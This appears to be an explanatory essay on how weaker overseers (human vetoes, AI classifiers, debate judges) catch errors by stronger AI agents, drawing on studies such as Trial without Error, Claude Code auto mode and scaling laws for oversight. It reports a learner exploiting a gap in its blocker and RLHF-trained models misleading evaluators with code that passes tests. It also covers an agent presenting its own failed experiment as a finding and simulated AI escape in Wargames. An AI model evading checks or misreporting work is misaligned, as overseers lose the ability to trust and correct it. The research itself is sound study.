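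Christiano doubts that people will need to patch agents one forbidden plan at a time, as in the story about heroin. In a comment on that article, he wrote that a design with this problem would probably be unworkable for many other reasons, and that reasonable people would mostly work on different designs. He had in mind agents that do what their overseer would approve of instead of pursuing a fixed goal of their own. Someone replied with a bet that such agents would, at some point, also end up searching a large space of options for the one that scores highest.

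## How well do weaker judges catch the errors of stronger players and AI systems?

An agent can find what its overseer misses without knowing anything about the overseer. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports an example from one of the first experiments that gave a person a real veto over a learning program. The experiment tested the veto on three Atari video games.

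The program learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that earned points. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the game in slow motion, blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe" and substituted a safe one. The program lost points each time it tried such a move. The researchers then trained a second program, the blocker, to imitate the person's decisions. The blocker replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

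The researchers chose one catastrophe for each game. In Pong it was moving the bat close to the bottom of the screen, in Space Invaders shooting your own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, the learner caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, it caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play both well. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 5 in every 1,000 frames to 1 in every 10,000, but did not eliminate deaths.

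The person needed no skill at the games, because a player could avoid all three catastrophes at the last moment. But the mistake that loses a point in Pong may come hundreds of frames before the ball goes past, so an overseer would have to understand the game to veto it.

### How the learner got past the blocker

In Road Runner, the learner could earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating the first level than by playing the harder second level. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the learner found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote to kill it. The blocker's training examples probably included nothing like this, and it did not block the behavior. The death rate rose almost to the level without oversight.

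The learner had no information that a blocker existed. Trying actions at random and repeating whatever earned points was enough for it to find the gap. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the blocker's 20,000 training examples, and the retrained version cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

In Pong, by contrast, the blocker worked even against a learner that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The catastrophe was simply the bat being near the bottom of the screen, so the learner could not find an unfamiliar version of it.

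When the researchers penalized catastrophes without blocking them, the learner never stopped causing them. In Pong, it seemed to forget how bad they were after avoiding them for a while, and had to cause a few more to relearn it. A long record of good behaviour was therefore not a reason to remove the veto.

The labour cost depends on how often the learner tries something catastrophic, because the blocker needs examples. In Pong, the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, one frame in 166 was a catastrophe, and the blocker needed about 120 of them:

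0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or about four and a half hours.

Teaching an automatic overseer what to stop takes longer when the agent is better behaved, because examples of catastrophes are rarer. Once the learner had mostly learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one frame in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting the same 120 examples from it would take about 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would have to watch Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, for at least a year.

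Later researchers applied human intervention to robots. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), most of their methods still rely on a person to watch the robot, decide when to step in and correct it. The paper proposes a method in which an AI agent makes these decisions and learns alongside the robot, while the person can still take over in an emergency.

### What people approve when an AI asks permission

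Many programmers now hold a veto over an AI agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked its users before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the figure was 97 per cent by August 2026.

An approval rate of 97 per cent proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfect overseer might approve even more. But Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it.

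Tiredness or habit seems to explain much of this. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have paid less attention.

Users check some other requests more carefully. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with danger. A plan describes what the user will get, and users know what they want, as Alice did when her assistant proposed a hotel.

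Anthropic also showed the dangerous commands to an AI classifier that decides whether an action can go ahead. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the classifier had allowed. If both had held a veto, they would have blocked 943, so adding the human check would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. A second checker is less useful when its mistakes overlap with the first's, as they did here: the testers caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5 per cent of those it missed.

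Anthropic wants its agents to work for longer without interruption, so it stands to benefit from this result. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users chose which mode to use, and may have chosen differently for risky jobs. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

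### How a weaker AI checks a stronger one

The classifier is a more encouraging example of a weak overseer than the testers are. In the version Anthropic first described, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the problems it had to catch was that Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, tended to do more than users had asked for.

The system first runs a quick check that errs towards blocking, then a slower one to reconsider whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both checks on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own staff and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

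| | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| First check only | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Both checks | 17% | 0.4% |

Adding the second check almost eliminates false alarms but lets through more than twice as many harmful actions. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, using both checks is better on average as long as a harmful action does less than about 7,800 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. Above that ratio, the first check alone is better. False alarms also do little harm here, because the agent usually finds another way to do the job.

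In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to, so a better forecast of what the command would do wouldn't have helped. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the classifier might take this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The classifier sees what the user asked for and what the agent tries to do, but none of the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve something. The classifier did worse when the researchers left in the explanations and the results of earlier commands. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person. This limits how many times the agent can try to find a version of an action that the classifier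 will approve.

Apollo Research, a British company that evaluates AI systems, also tested the classifier by inserting invented attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier at first missed 12 per cent of them. After Anthropic gave it more information about the projects it was protecting, it missed 7 per cent, and part of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

### One adviser or two?

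An overseer who does listen to explanations may do better with two opposing advisers than with one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. The judges chose between two answers without reading the story. The advisers were AI models that had read it and could quote from it. A program checked each quotation, so the judges could see which were genuine.

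In a debate, each answer had its own adviser, and the advisers argued for three rounds. In the alternative, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions.

| | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposing advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The figures are the percentage of questions that judges answered correctly. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so a single adviser barely helped the AI judges.

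The 78 per cent probably overstates how well an overseer would do, because it averages honest and misleading advisers, and a veto has to work when the adviser is arguing for the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues found that the misleading advisers caused most of the trouble.

The researchers also made the advisers more persuasive by having each one write several arguments and using the one most likely to convince a judge. This made AI judges more accurate in debates, because the advisers improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones, but less accurate when there was only one adviser. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for correct answers, so choosing among several arguments mostly improved their case for wrong ones.

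When the human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest adviser had argued badly, usually by picking poor quotations. With a single adviser, the most common reason was that the judge had failed to get the crucial quotations from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opposing adviser has a reason to provide those quotations.

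Judges also had some idea of when they might be wrong. They were at least 75 per cent confident on 65 per cent of the questions, and got 94 per cent of those right. An overseer could therefore block any action whose safety is still in doubt after a debate, though that would mean blocking many actions.

These judges were weaker than the advisers only because they hadn't read the story, and they could follow an argument just as well. The checked quotations also mattered. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the adviser with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

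Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested wider gaps by using weaker AI models to judge stronger ones in reading, mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the researchers randomly assigned the adviser an answer to defend. But this comparison doesn't establish that debate makes a judge reliable. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the study as also identifying conditions under which weak judges fail.

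A single unreliable adviser can still be useful if it isn't trying to win. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, let people discuss hard questions with an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, people did substantially better than they did alone, and better than the assistant alone.

### When most of the advisers lie

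Members of the online forum LessWrong tried a harder version in 2023. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, a human player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with three advisers. One was honest and two were trying to make the player lose, but the player didn't know which was which.

A majority vote among the advisers is useless in this game because the liars have the majority, so the player has to judge the advisers' reasons. If the honest adviser warns that a move loses the queen in two turns, a weak player can check this on the board, but the player may have to take on trust a warning that the move will leave the pawns badly placed 20 turns later. The liars can also give good advice on most moves and lie only about the few that decide the game.

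One game among volunteers can't show how often the honest adviser would prevail. But the set-up is closer to overseeing a dangerous agent than the reading tests are, because the player must make a series of decisions, and one bad move at the wrong time can lose the game.

### Training an AI to win approval

Developers often train AI models by rewarding them for answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This method rewards answers that look correct to the raters, but those answers may be wrong.

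*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how accurately human evaluators judged a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. After the training, the evaluators approved more wrong answers.

The programming task shows how this happened. The trained model wrote programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators had devised. Training left the faults in place but removed the few warning signs the evaluators relied on, since the programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people usually check for.

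Training selected for this behavior by rewarding whatever people approved. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and unlike the trader with his options, it hadn't planned to get past the evaluators. The researchers also found that testing a method on models deliberately made misleading is a poor way to tell whether it can catch this kind of error.

The evaluators' hit rate before the training would have poorly predicted the rate afterwards. If developers train an agent on its overseer's approvals, the overseer's vetoes gradually become less useful, even if the overseer's judgement stays as good.

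### Can AI systems judge their own kind?

AI checkers don't tire after 50 requests, but they have their own biases. In a large experiment on screening job applications, language models consistently preferred CVs they had written themselves to those written by people or other models, even when the quality was the same.

A checker with this preference would be most lenient when it should be strict, because the agent it checks may be a copy of itself or a closely related model. Anthropic's classifier might be less affected, though this is only a guess, because it compares commands with rules and doesn't grade the quality of the work.

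AI systems can also misjudge their own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six recent models met the standard the group sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 per cent of the attempts produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reviewer could have found the error by looking at the empty answers, without knowing much about AI, but might well have believed the conclusion if they had seen nothing else.

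Small models can be good checkers on narrow tasks. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have improved a strong language model in some respect with feedback from a small, specialised one. However, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening.

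### Putting the gap on a scale

Most of these experiments compare one kind of judge with one kind of agent. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how an overseer's success changes as the gap in strength between it and its opponent widens. They had AI models of different strengths play four games, in which each model played both the overseer and the opponent trying to defeat oversight.

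They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win one game in 11. Each model got one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The researchers compared both ratings with the model's general rating, which came from a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

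They expected skill at any game to have a floor and a ceiling, with a steady rise in between, and first checked this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who always leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can't lose. Once a model has worked this out, being cleverer doesn't help. A ceiling this low would help an overseer, because a moderately able player can compete with a far superior one.

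Engels and colleagues also studied chains of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a still stronger one, and every step has to succeed. A chain helps only when overseers have an advantage over equally strong opponents. Suppose skill rises point for point with general strength, and the total gap is 400 points. If the overseers' advantage is also 400 points, a single step succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 76 per cent of the time, so both succeed 58 per cent of the time. If overseers have no advantage, a single step succeeds 9 per cent of the time and the two-step chain only 6 per cent.

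For each game, the researchers estimated the success of the best chain across a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate, with a weaker judge | 51.7% |
| Mafia, finding the one traitor among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code, finding deliberate faults in programs | 10.0% |
| Wargames, stopping a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate may be the one that looks like an exception because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

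These percentages are estimates from lines that the researchers fitted to the results, and some of the results look better for the overseer. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest opponents won little more than half their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10 per cent probably comes from extending the lines to opponents stronger than any in the experiment. Stronger models won more often only because more of their faults worked as intended. Overseers were no more likely to miss a working fault if a stronger model had written it.

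In the main debate test, the result depended on the judge's strength and hardly at all on the debaters'. The same was roughly true in Wargames, where stronger overseers won more often but stronger opponents didn't. So the size of the gap in strength doesn't determine success by itself, and an overseer who improves may do better even if the agent improves just as much. However, all the opponents were following instructions to misbehave, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that pretending to escape is very different from escaping.

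### Specific flags and rare dangers

Judges did best when they had something narrow to check. A judge can easily check where a bat is on a screen, whether a quotation appears in a story, or whether a command breaks a written rule, however clever the agent is. Judges did worse when, like the programming evaluators, they had to decide without help whether a whole piece of work was sound.

In the earlier example with one harmful proposal in 10,000, a veto was worth having only if the hit rate was about ten times the false alarm rate. That ratio gives a way to compare some of these judges.

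| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People answering questions about a story without help | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| People who read a debate first | 88% | 12% | 7 |
| People approving a coding agent's commands | 14% | 3% | 5 |
| The AI classifier with both checks | 83% | 0.4% | about 200 |

The comparison is rough. The 3 per cent is the share of all requests that Claude Code's users reject, and some of those rejections are surely justified. The 14 per cent comes from a different group of people, the testers.

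Of these judges, only the classifier meets the standard, mostly because it rarely blocks harmless actions. The people who read a debate had a slightly higher hit rate than the classifier, but they would have blocked one in eight harmless actions.

The debate figures may also overstate how well a real overseer would do. In those experiments, one of the two answers was always wrong, so the judges had a reason to look for an error every time. A person approving an agent's commands may see hundreds of harmless ones in a row. The testers' hit rate fell by more than two thirds over a session, although the dangerous commands did not get harder to recognise.
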